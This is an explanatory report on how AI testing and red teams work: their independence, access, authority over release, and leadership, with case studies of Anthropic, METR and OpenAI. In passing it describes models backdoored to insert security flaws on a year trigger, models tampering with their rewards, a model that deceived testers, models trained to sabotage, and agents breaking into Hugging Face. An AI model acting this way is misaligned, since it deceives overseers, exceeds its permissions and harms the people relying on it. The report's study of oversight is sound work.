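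Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, measured the quality of decisions. Groups of three had to combine what each member knew to choose the best of four job candidates. When all three members initially favoured the same wrong candidate, only 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose correctly. When members disagreed but none favoured the best candidate, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose correctly. When members disagreed and one of them favoured the best candidate, 26 of 42 groups (62%) chose correctly.

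Disagreement seemed to help even when everyone was wrong, but having someone who was right helped more. The evidence for the first effect is weaker. The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and the original experiment by Stasser and Titus found no such benefit. In that experiment, 12% of divided groups succeeded, compared with 24% of groups that agreed.

The divided groups in the 2006 experiment also talked longer, about 26 minutes on average compared with 15, and mentioned 71% of the available facts rather than 54%. A laboratory that ends its release meeting after 15 minutes may therefore get little from disagreement among the people present. Groups with a single dissenter did about as well as groups in which all three members wanted different candidates.

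A manager can't order people to disagree sincerely, but can find out whether they already do. Before a release meeting, when testers write down their worrying results, they could also privately note whether they think the model is safe enough to release. If their answers differ, the manager can put people from both sides on the review. If everyone agrees, assigning a devil's advocate is a reasonable second best.

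### Task conflict and relationship conflict

If disagreement improves decisions, we might expect teams that argue more to perform better. On average they perform slightly worse.

Psychologists distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the content and goals of the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. Two testers have a task conflict if they dispute whether a reply counts as harmful, and a relationship conflict if each thinks the other is a fool.

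Yuan, Yin and Sun pooled 268 samples of teams in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* and found a correlation of ρ = −0.09 between task conflict and performance. Earlier meta-analyses had disagreed. De Dreu and Weingart estimated the correlation at −0.23, and a 2012 update, with fewer than half as many samples as Yuan and colleagues used, estimated it at −0.01.

| Kind of performance | Task conflict: ρ (95% interval) | Relationship conflict: ρ (95% interval) |
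|---|---|---|
| All kinds | −0.09 (−0.14 to −0.04) | −0.28 (−0.32 to −0.24) |
| General effectiveness | −0.21 (−0.28 to −0.15) | −0.37 (−0.43 to −0.31) |
| Innovativeness | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.14) | −0.24 (−0.34 to −0.15) |
| Quality of decisions | 0.19 (−0.29 to 0.67) | −0.04 (−0.41 to 0.33) |

The figures that matter most to a testing team are the least certain. The average correlation for task conflict becomes positive for innovation and decision quality, but both intervals include zero, and the decision-quality estimate rests on only eight samples. The effect of task conflict also varies widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings.

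Much seems to depend on whether arguments about the work turn personal. Yuan and colleagues looked at how closely the two kinds of conflict went together in each sample, and their estimates give this line:

expected correlation of task conflict with performance = 0.07 − 0.40 × (correlation between task and relationship conflict)

If the two kinds of conflict correlate at 0.60, the expected effect of task conflict is −0.17. The expected effect is zero at a correlation of about 0.18 and slightly positive below that. However, the estimate at zero correlation, 0.07, is too uncertain to show that the benefit is real.

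The estimates also vary by type of work, from −0.34 for teams doing production or service work to −0.05 for teams making decisions. A testing team does both kinds of work. It makes sense to argue before a test about which prompts to use and afterwards about what the results mean, but arguing about the method while 500 prompts are running mostly causes delay.

Some of the negative average may come from how researchers measured conflict. When they asked members about debates and discussions rather than conflicts and disagreements, the average was about 0.17, compared with −0.12 for the standard questionnaire. The relation between conflict and performance was also close to zero when researchers measured performance later than conflict, so some teams may have argued because they were already failing. Both patterns faded when Yuan and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies.

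The meta-analysis covers only conflict inside a team, but a red team's main dispute is often with the people who built the system. The findings are still a good reason for testers to limit their criticism to things the developers can check.

### Anthropic's stress-testing team

In January 2024 Anthropic announced a three-person Alignment Stress-Testing team led by Evan Hubinger. The team is meant to attack the company's own methods for making models behave as intended, known as alignment techniques, and the tests used to judge whether those techniques worked. The Frontier Red Team examines what a model can do, while this team examines whether Anthropic's reasons for trusting a model are sound. It also looks for safety mistakes the company may be making, and has asked the public for criticisms it hasn't heard before.

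The team counts *Sleeper Agents* as its first big project. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger discusses this work and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which examined whether models that learn to flatter users go on to tamper with their own rewards.

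The team later gained a more formal role. Hubinger (2024), in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, noted that the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk, requires internal review.

The best public evidence of how Anthropic treats the team's objections is a 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work or safeguards. The report resembles a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not fully negligible." The stress-testing team and METR each reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews with it.

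The team that wrote the report largely agreed with the reviews and saw many ways to improve both the report and the company's safeguards, some of which they listed in an appendix. They rejected some criticisms and thought more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but they considered the subject too urgent to wait.

The objections therefore changed what the authors were willing to concede in public, which is more than most internal critics can show. This doesn't show that the objections led Anthropic to change a safeguard or a release. The authors also answered the two reviews together, so it is hard to separate the influence of the company's own critics from METR's. A public list of each objection, who made it and what the company did about it would be much better evidence.

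Hubinger also co-wrote a study in which Anthropic's methods worked. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave five models to a person working with an automated auditing agent. Three of the models had learned to sabotage Anthropic, and the auditor identified all three without accusing either of the other two. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result is only weak evidence that the methods would catch a model that does.

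### Critics who always object

Colleagues come to expect objections from a permanent critic, which is less often a problem for a sincere dissenter. Suppose one release in ten has a serious flaw. If the stress testers object to every release, the chance of a flaw after an objection is still 10%. If they object to 90% of flawed releases and 30% of sound ones, an objection raises the chance to 25%. If they object to 90% of flawed releases but only 5% of sound ones, it rises to 67%. A critic therefore becomes more persuasive by sometimes reporting that a safeguard worked, as long as she has tried hard to break it.

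People who are paid to object, or who work beside the developers every day, may also run out of new ideas. Based on Nemeth's findings, colleagues may stop engaging with critics because of their role, even when their arguments are good.

The usual reply is that an attack that works is persuasive whether the tester was worried about the model or just doing her job. If she can make a model reveal a password, an engineer can repeat the attack and see the result. Nemeth's participants heard only arguments, which they couldn't check this way, so her results probably apply least to failures that a red team can reproduce.

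This reply holds only for what a demonstration can show. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training could fail to remove a hidden behaviour that the researchers had put there themselves. A sceptic can accept this result and still doubt that ordinary training would produce anything similar. An attack also cannot prove that a team has tested too little, or that a safety case rests on a weak assumption. Executives have to judge objections like these by argument, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that they should hear the argument from someone who believes it and has not been asked to make it.

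A sincere critic may still fail to persuade. The Catholic Church abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983. It later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint, but after hearing him it decided that his argument was irrelevant.

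## Independence and authority over release

Outside testers of AI models often have independence, which is freedom from the people whose work they judge, but lack authority, which here means the power to delay or stop a release.

### Four kinds of independence

A team has independent judgement if its members report what they believe, regardless of what the developers want to hear. Nobody can observe this directly, so people usually check three other things. The reporting line is independent if the people who built the system can't promote, reassign or dismiss the testers. The funding is independent if those people don't pay the team and the team doesn't hope to sell them anything else. A team has the right to publish if it can make its findings public without asking permission.

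A team can have any of these without the others. A professor who takes nothing from a company may still go easy on it because she admires its founders. An employee may write a harsh memo but not be allowed to share it outside the company. Financial independence can also be partial. METR refuses payment from AI companies, but it has used tokens they supplied, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Losing those tokens would presumably hinder its work.

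Independence does not by itself give a reviewer authority. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR could publish this disagreement, but because it is not a regulator, Anthropic was free to keep its own conclusion.

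Sam McCandlish co-founded Anthropic, leads much of its safety work and is the officer in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He probably has far more say over a release than METR does, but he is far less independent of the company.

Whether testers should be able to stop a release themselves depends on how often they raise false alarms. In the earlier example, critics object to 90% of flawed releases and 30% of sound ones, and one release in ten is flawed. If every objection stopped a release, they would block 9 flawed releases and 27 sound ones out of every 100. Executives would probably not tolerate this for long. Authority also gives other people a stronger reason to pressure the testers, because a finding that can stop a release matters more to them than one that ends up in an appendix.

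### Red teamers under pressure

The best evidence of such pressure comes from China. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who did red teaming or worked close to it. The first two interviews were used to improve the questions, and the other 15 formed the study. Six of the 15 participants worked inside technology companies, five did research at universities, two were at outside red-teaming firms and two were on government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

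Testing came late. Eleven described testing that began after the software had been built, and four described testing just before release. A serious flaw found that late is expensive to fix, and those who would have to fix it often outrank those who found it. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

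One tester's team got a weather forecasting system to produce fake disaster reports, which the leaders at first thought might make good promotional material on social media. The testers then got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders, known as the blue team, could not fix this because the weakness lay in the system's basic design. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said they wanted the blue team to win.

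Another tester recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to save trouble later. Both testers worked for outside firms. An outside firm has a separate reporting line, but it still needs the client's money, and its managers can pass the client's wishes on to the testers.

Sometimes the limits on a test were written down in advance. At a social media company, four people divided a list of banned keywords among themselves, and each checked whether an AI that wrote comments would use the words in their part. They discussed nothing beyond the list. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop described the incentive to do no more than the rules require. She said her company only needed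 to avoid being the least compliant in the industry, not to be safe, since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

Closeness to developers can also narrow what red teamers test. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the bugs its training suggests, and so fall into traps set by the defenders. He was a university researcher, so his account is weaker evidence about what happens inside companies. The auditing exercise at Anthropic also gives some reason to doubt it, since the three teams that could search the training data all found the hidden objective. Inside knowledge probably helps a team find some faults and distracts it from others.

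A manager can also narrow a test by asking for originality. One expert's manager told the team to be imaginative and skip any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed the weaknesses it relied on. But fixes can fail, and an ordinary criminal would try the documented attacks first.

Some testers did have influence. One found that ChatGPT could rewrite a single piece of misinformation into many convincing versions. His colleagues adopted the method, and the red team began to lead exercises that the blue team used to lead. University researchers also reported findings directly to the regulators of the models they tested, which companies largely avoided doing.

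Interviews like these can show that something happens and how, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 45% to 92%, and this sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through social networks and asked participants to suggest others. People with grievances may have been keener to talk, and may know others with grievances. In most disputes, the researchers heard only the red teamers' side, not the bosses' or the blue teams'.

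Nobody measured results, so Ren and colleagues can't say whether the teams under pressure missed more faults than teams left alone, or whether the weather system's designers eventually repaired it. The keyword lists partly reflect Chinese rules on content, so they may have no close equivalent elsewhere. Late testing and junior testers seem more likely than the keyword lists to occur in other countries, but a study of 15 people in one country doesn't establish that.

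### What military doctrine advises

Armed forces worried about these problems long before AI companies did. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed military red teams in 2003. The board said that red teams need protection by senior leaders ("top cover"), carefully chosen members and plenty of contact with the blue team. It warned that a bureaucracy can capture a red team, and that a team too far from the decisions becomes just another outside critic.

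Micah Zenko writes in *Red Team* (2015) that the boss has to want the red team's work, and that the team should be far enough outside the organisation to be objective but close enough to understand it. In its guide to red teaming, the UK Ministry of Defence tells commanders to plan for a red team from the start, since it can't work as an afterthought. They should also choose a suitable leader and listen to that person about who else should join.

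The teams that Ren and colleagues describe often lacked all of this. Their bosses sided against them, they were brought in after the design was fixed, and some organisations staffed them with whoever was cheapest. These findings make the doctrine more plausible, but it is based on experience and case histories, and nobody has tested it by randomly giving some red teams support from senior leaders and withholding it from others.

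Majumdar and colleagues agree with the British guide on timing. They argue that AI companies miss the point of red teaming by attacking only what they have already built. They cite the unit that Israeli military intelligence set up after the 1973 Yom Kippur War to challenge prevailing assumptions. They want AI red teams to start by asking whether a problem needs AI.

Starting early makes testers less independent, though, because a tester who approved a design has a reason to find it sound later. A laboratory with enough people could have one group criticise the plans and another attack the finished system.

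Top cover, or protection from a senior leader, is also harder to arrange in a company than in the military. A general usually wants to find the flaws in a plan before the enemy exploits them. The executive who protects an AI red team may also have promised investors a release by a certain date, and a serious finding puts protecting the team in conflict with keeping that promise.

### The argument for outsiders

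One response is to have outsiders do the testing. The argument for this depends on three claims: insiders are biased towards release, outsiders are less biased, and outsiders can see enough to judge. There is some evidence against each.

Insiders have something to gain from good news. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public in November 2026, and staff who own shares will be richer if the sale goes well. The company seems to accept this point, since it says that outside evaluators should not own any part of it or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

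A small example shows how a company's public account can differ from its private one. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

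The public statement was literally true if the figure was 1.97, so this does not prove dishonesty. But omitting the doubts favored the company, and the public learned of them only because an outsider had read both versions.

Outside evaluators have their own reasons to be lenient. The developer usually chooses them and can decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated after agents powered by OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redacted information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents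 had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

They deserve credit for admitting this. Their admission shows that an evaluator can refuse a company's money, disagree with the company in public and still have a reason to soften its own wording.

A competitor has less reason than a model's developer to be lenient when testing it. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall. Each company knew that the other was about to publish too, which may have encouraged both fairness and politeness. The models were already on sale, so the tests couldn't have delayed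 their first release.

### Whether outsiders can see enough

Testers can report only the flaws they notice, so they need access as well as independence. Suppose an insider has an 80% chance of noticing a certain flaw and, having noticed it, a 50% chance of reporting it plainly. For an outsider who can only send prompts, those chances are 30% and 95%. The flaw then reaches the report 40% of the time with the insider and about 29% of the time with the outsider. If giving the outsider an employee's access raises their chance of noticing the flaw to 70%, it reaches the report about 67% of the time.

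These numbers are invented. The outsider has a 95% chance of reporting a flaw they notice, so they do better than the insider only if their access gives them more than a 42% chance of noticing it. Using both is better still, since at least one of them reports the flaw about 80% of the time if they work separately.

In practice, the developer controls outside testers' access to the model. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), the company picks the testers, gives them instructions and decides which version of the model they will use. An early version without safeguards is better for finding out what the model can do, while a late version is closer to what customers will use. Both reasons are sensible, but testers who receive only one version can't check what the other would have shown.

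The UK AI Security Institute is a government body but not a regulator. It tests models that companies agree to share, and the companies keep the decision to release them and the responsibility for it.

Outsiders also have to notice when data is missing. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A less experienced team might have written its report after two days without knowing that anything was missing.

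Insiders can make outside review easier. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage in 2025, the company gave it an unredacted copy, answered its questions and let it interview key employees. METR also received a draft of the review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. An outsider who starts with the internal critics' objections doesn't have to rediscover them, and can check which ones the company left out of the public version. However, the outsider may then examine only the issues the insiders examined.

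A reviewer with good access may still disagree with the developer. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR had access to five passages omitted from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In particular, METR thought a staff survey on AI use was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

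### Access and the right to publish

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic changed several times in the autumn of 2026. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September under an unpaid agreement. The next month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed part of the company's August report under older terms (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. By then, METR had a team in Anthropic's offices.

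| METR's work | What it had access to | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, for 10 business days | Review and edit it |
| Review of the section on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed | About 11 weeks of internal data, and staff interviews | Redact non-public information |
| Team inside the company | Company hardware, offices and internal systems | Redact narrow categories of information, with no veto |

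The strictest terms let Anthropic veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. The November assessment was the most heavily redacted. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

This is probably because the first review used little confidential information, while the November assessment used a great deal. More access lets an evaluator reach a better conclusion, but more of the supporting evidence is then confidential. A company could therefore give an evaluator full access and still leave the public with a conclusion that nobody else can check.

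McCandlish defended the redactions in a post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

This argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for the company, because information that is dangerous to publish can also be commercially valuable. METR at least saw the evidence and could say whether its findings depended on what had been removed. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore trust METR instead of having to trust the company.

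A right to veto, like OpenAI's old exit agreements, can have an effect even if no one uses it. Authors who know that a company can block their work may leave out a harsh paragraph before the company sees it. Nothing in the review by Jurkovic and colleagues suggests that this happened, but the published text would not show it if it had. A statement that the company made no redactions is therefore only moderately reassuring.

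### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. Citing two unnamed people, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Indian Express that, as late as October 5, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what these evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

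On October 15, Anthropic announced its terms for the six METR employees in its offices, who have roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The highest level, which only METR has so far, adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

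Even METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic is worried about leaks because METR also works with its competitors. The METR employees inside Anthropic can't share what they learn, even with METR colleagues who work on other projects with Anthropic. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to notice a problem that occurs at several companies.

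Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners, who work inside large banks because the banks know their own risks best. It admits that the comparison isn't perfect, and the differences are important. METR can write a report but can't order changes, as a bank regulator can. Anthropic also chose to invite METR, whereas a bank can't refuse its examiners.

Faculty, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, is a harder case. It is part of Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture seems to fail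 that test. Even if Accenture is too large to depend on any single client, the people whose bonuses come from the joint business may still prefer a favorable report.

OpenAI had not presented its own plan for embedded evaluators by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR and Redwood's three-week attack on its monitoring system was much narrower in scope.

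There may be too few evaluators to meet demand. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was nevertheless struggling to hire enough researchers, according to its chief executive, Beth Barnes. If few people can do this work, companies have fewer evaluators to choose from than it appears, and an evaluator that loses its access will be hard to replace.

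It is too early to say whether embedded evaluators find more than other outsiders. METR's November assessment is the best example so far of the value of deep access, but McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

### Tests and release decisions

A company's own testers can contribute to a very expensive release decision. In the clearest recent case where testing seems to have changed a release, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, having planned to release it to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

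OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, and politicians and regulators were watching, so the same test result might not have stopped the release a year before. Executives probably give a finding more weight when they have just seen what happens if they ignore one.

It is also hard to tell whether outsiders' warnings change release decisions. In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it often deceived people, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version instead, but it might have done so without the warning.

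Other warnings have not stopped a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites this as a fault that OpenAI's testing failed to catch. The formal tests did miss it, but by OpenAI's own account some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

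Those testers had sound judgement and nobody had silenced them, but they lacked authority over the release, or a measurement that could be weighed against the others. A laboratory that wants such impressions to count could decide in advance how many worried experts are enough to delay a release until someone has investigated.

The public often can't tell whether testing influenced a release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests, and until then outsiders didn't know whether Google had run any. Known cases also give a skewed picture, because improvements that a company quietly makes after a test rarely make the news, and neither do ignored warnings when nothing goes wrong afterwards.

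A testing team without a veto can sometimes rely on a rule that its employer has to obey. One of the red teamers in China tested an app that lets people try on clothes and makeup virtually. At first the app's results fell short of what Apple required for its App Store, which put the company under a lot of pressure. People joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. But the director couldn't solve the problem by telling the testers to go easy, because Apple decided whether the app met the standard. Anthropic's early warning threshold is also a rule, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed that threshold.

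## Leadership, time and support

Few testing teams have an outside body like Apple to enforce their standards, so most depend on leaders who can get them what they need. These leaders have two jobs. Within the team, they set goals, coach people and settle who decides when members disagree. They also secure staff, computing power and time from the rest of the organisation, and protect the team from people who want a particular result.

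*Leadership in teams* (Morgeson, DeRue and Karam, 2010) describes 15 functions of team leadership, which people inside or outside the team can perform. If a head of testing runs excellent meetings but loses every argument about the budget, somebody else can sometimes make up for that weakness.

In Ferringer's account, Christopher Ventura, an intelligence officer who has led seven teams, gives an example of leading from within. He brings the team whatever problem he is struggling with and withholds his own opinion so that it doesn't bias theirs. A head of testing could do the same in a release meeting, but it would not help a team that has had only three days to test the model.

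### Hackman's six conditions

Hackman argued that leaders can put six conditions in place that together make good work more likely, and that no single ingredient makes a team effective. The examples below apply these conditions to AI testing.

1. A real team, which O'Reilly's summary of his book describes as well defined, stable and interdependent. Six contractors who change every month and never see each other's results don't qualify.
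2. A compelling purpose. "Find out whether this model could help an amateur grow a pathogen" gives people more to aim at than "test for biological risk."
3. The right people, who have the skills the work needs and can work with others.
4. Clear norms of conduct, such as a rule that everyone logs failed attacks as well as successful ones.
5. Organisational support, which for testers includes computing power and access to the model.
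6. Well-timed coaching, for instance after the first round of attacks, when the team has something to learn from.

Most of these conditions are settled before the work starts, often by someone more senior than the team's leader. Kelman's *4 ingredients of successful teams* reports Hackman's advice that senior leaders should set the purpose and let the team choose how to achieve it. The Chinese companies that gave their testers a list of banned words did close to the opposite.

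Not every group of testers needs to be a real team. Hackman thought some tasks are better done alone, and red teamers who attack a model separately may lose little if they hardly know each other. People who have to agree on whether a model is safe depend on each other much more.

The evidence for stable teams includes a figure Kelman takes from Hackman: 73% of the airline incidents noted by US accident investigators happened on a crew's first day of flying together. Whether this means first-day flights are riskier, and by how much, depends on what share of all flights they make up. If they make up half, their incident risk is 2.7 times that of other flights, but if they make up 73%, the risk is the same.

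Project Looking Glass shows why Hackman cared more about conditions than about who was in charge. In the run set in a coastal city, the struggling blue team agreed only to replace its young leader with a more experienced navy officer. The officer helped the team prepare its briefing, but the team still missed the main attack. The change came late, so this is a weak test of her leadership. But a new leader couldn't quickly fix the team's vague task or the hostility between its members.

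### The 60-30-10 split

Hackman attributed 60% of the variation in team effectiveness to the six conditions, 30% to how well the team is launched and 10% to the leader's hands-on coaching while the team works. He called this split "my best estimate", so it is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. For testers, the launch would include agreeing on what counts as a failure and who tests what.

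The three figures add up to 100%, which leaves no share for luck or the difficulty of the task. In AI testing, the model has a large effect on what a team finds. Coaching also appears twice, as a condition and as the last 10%.

Still, 60% is more plausible than it looks. A condition that correlates with performance at 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation, so six such conditions would together account for about 60% if they were unrelated. In practice, an organisation that gives a team a clear purpose probably also tends to give it good people and enough support, so the conditions would overlap and together explain less.

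In *The Team Diagnostic Survey and the 60-30-10 rule for coaching teams*, on the 6 Team Conditions website, a colleague who developed a survey with Hackman calls the 60-30-10 split a "helpful heuristic" for where leaders should put their energy. The colleague also claims that the six conditions account for 80% of the variance in performance, which is hard to believe as a general result. If the survey had a reliability of 0.8 and the performance ratings 0.7, even a perfect relation between conditions and performance would show up as only 56% of the variance. The website also promotes the survey.

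*How Leaders Foster Self-Managing Team Effectiveness* (Wageman, 2001), a field study of teams that managed their own work, provides better evidence for Hackman's priorities. How leaders set up a team and how well they coached it both affected how members got along and how satisfied they were, but only the setup affected how well the team did its task. Good coaching also helped well-designed teams more than badly designed ones, and bad coaching hurt well-designed teams less. This supports setting up a testing team properly before hiring it a coach, but it doesn't support any particular percentages.

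### How much leaders' behaviour matters

Psychologists often divide leaders' behaviour into task-focused behaviour, such as assigning work and setting standards, and person-focused behaviour, such as supporting members and giving them more say. A meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues, *What type of leadership behaviors are functional in teams?* (2006), found that both were associated with better results. Ceri-Booms, Curseu and Oerlemans pooled 89 samples in *Task and person-focused leadership behaviors and team performance* (2017) and separated people's opinions of performance from objective measures.

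| Meta-analysis and kind of leadership | Correlation with perceived or subjective performance | Correlation with productivity (2006) or objective performance (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, task-focused | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2006, person-focused | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2017, task-focused | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 2017, person-focused | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The second column of figures is probably the better guide. A team whose leader is above the median has a 61% chance of performing above the median if the correlation is 0.33, and a 56% chance if it is 0.18. Ceri-Booms and colleagues also found stronger correlations when leaders rated their own behaviour, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on its managers' ratings of themselves.

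Person-focused leadership had a much stronger link with team learning, at 0.56 in the 2006 meta-analysis. Giving members more authority accounted for nearly 30% of the variance in learning. As with psychological safety, this doesn't show that these teams produced much better work.

A team can also share its leadership. For example, a biologist might decide which pathogen tests to run while a hacker decides how to attack the network. *A meta-analysis of shared leadership and team effectiveness* (Wang, Waldman and Zhang, 2014) pooled 42 samples and found a correlation of ρ = 0.34 between shared leadership and effectiveness. The correlation was 0.18 when members shared traditional leadership, such as organising the work and looking after people, and 0.34 when they shared the role of inspiring each other and offering a vision. Shared leadership was also more closely related to members' attitudes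 and how they worked together than to their performance.

Studies disagree on whether shared leadership helps more when work is complex. Wang and colleagues found stronger effects in more complex work, but *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations* (D'Innocenzo, Mathieu and Kukenberger, 2016), which analysed 50 effects from 3,198 teams, found weaker effects on more complex tasks. The complexity of AI testing is therefore not a reason for or against sharing leadership. The sensible choice may vary by decision, just as the leadership style associated with better scores in cyber-defence competitions varied by task. For example, a biologist on the team can choose her own tests, but the team still needs to decide who signs the final conclusion.

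Researchers study leading on a team's behalf under the name boundary management. It includes what MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Comparative Advantage of X-Teams* calls ambassadorial activity, such as lobbying for resources and keeping senior people on the team's side. *A Contingency Framework for the Performance Consequences of Team Boundary Management* (Leicht-Deobald, Backmann and colleagues, 2023) pooled 85 studies of 10,848 teams and found that teams that did more boundary management performed better. The link was stronger when formal leaders did the work than when ordinary members did. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because leaders are better at shielding a team from outside demands.

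On average, shielding a team helped less than seeking information or coordinating with others, and dealing with people inside the organisation helped less than dealing with outsiders. A testing team can't rely on these averages alone, because outside experts may give it useful advice, but only its own company can let it use the company's chips or delay a release.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

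The best-known dispute over resources for AI safety work concerns a research team rather than a testing team. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike, a senior researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

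Quartz reports that, according to one source, OpenAI never made clear whether it had promised the team 20% of its computing power each year for four years or 5% a year, for a total of 20%. Either way, the promise was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it would shrink relative to the company's total as the company bought more chips. If that total doubled every year, 20% in the first year would be 2.5% by the fourth, and 5% would be about 0.6%.

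According to about six sources who spoke to Fortune (2024), the team's total computing budget never came close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, Quartz reported. According to OODA Loop, a team member also said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised computing power, which kept the team from doing its work.

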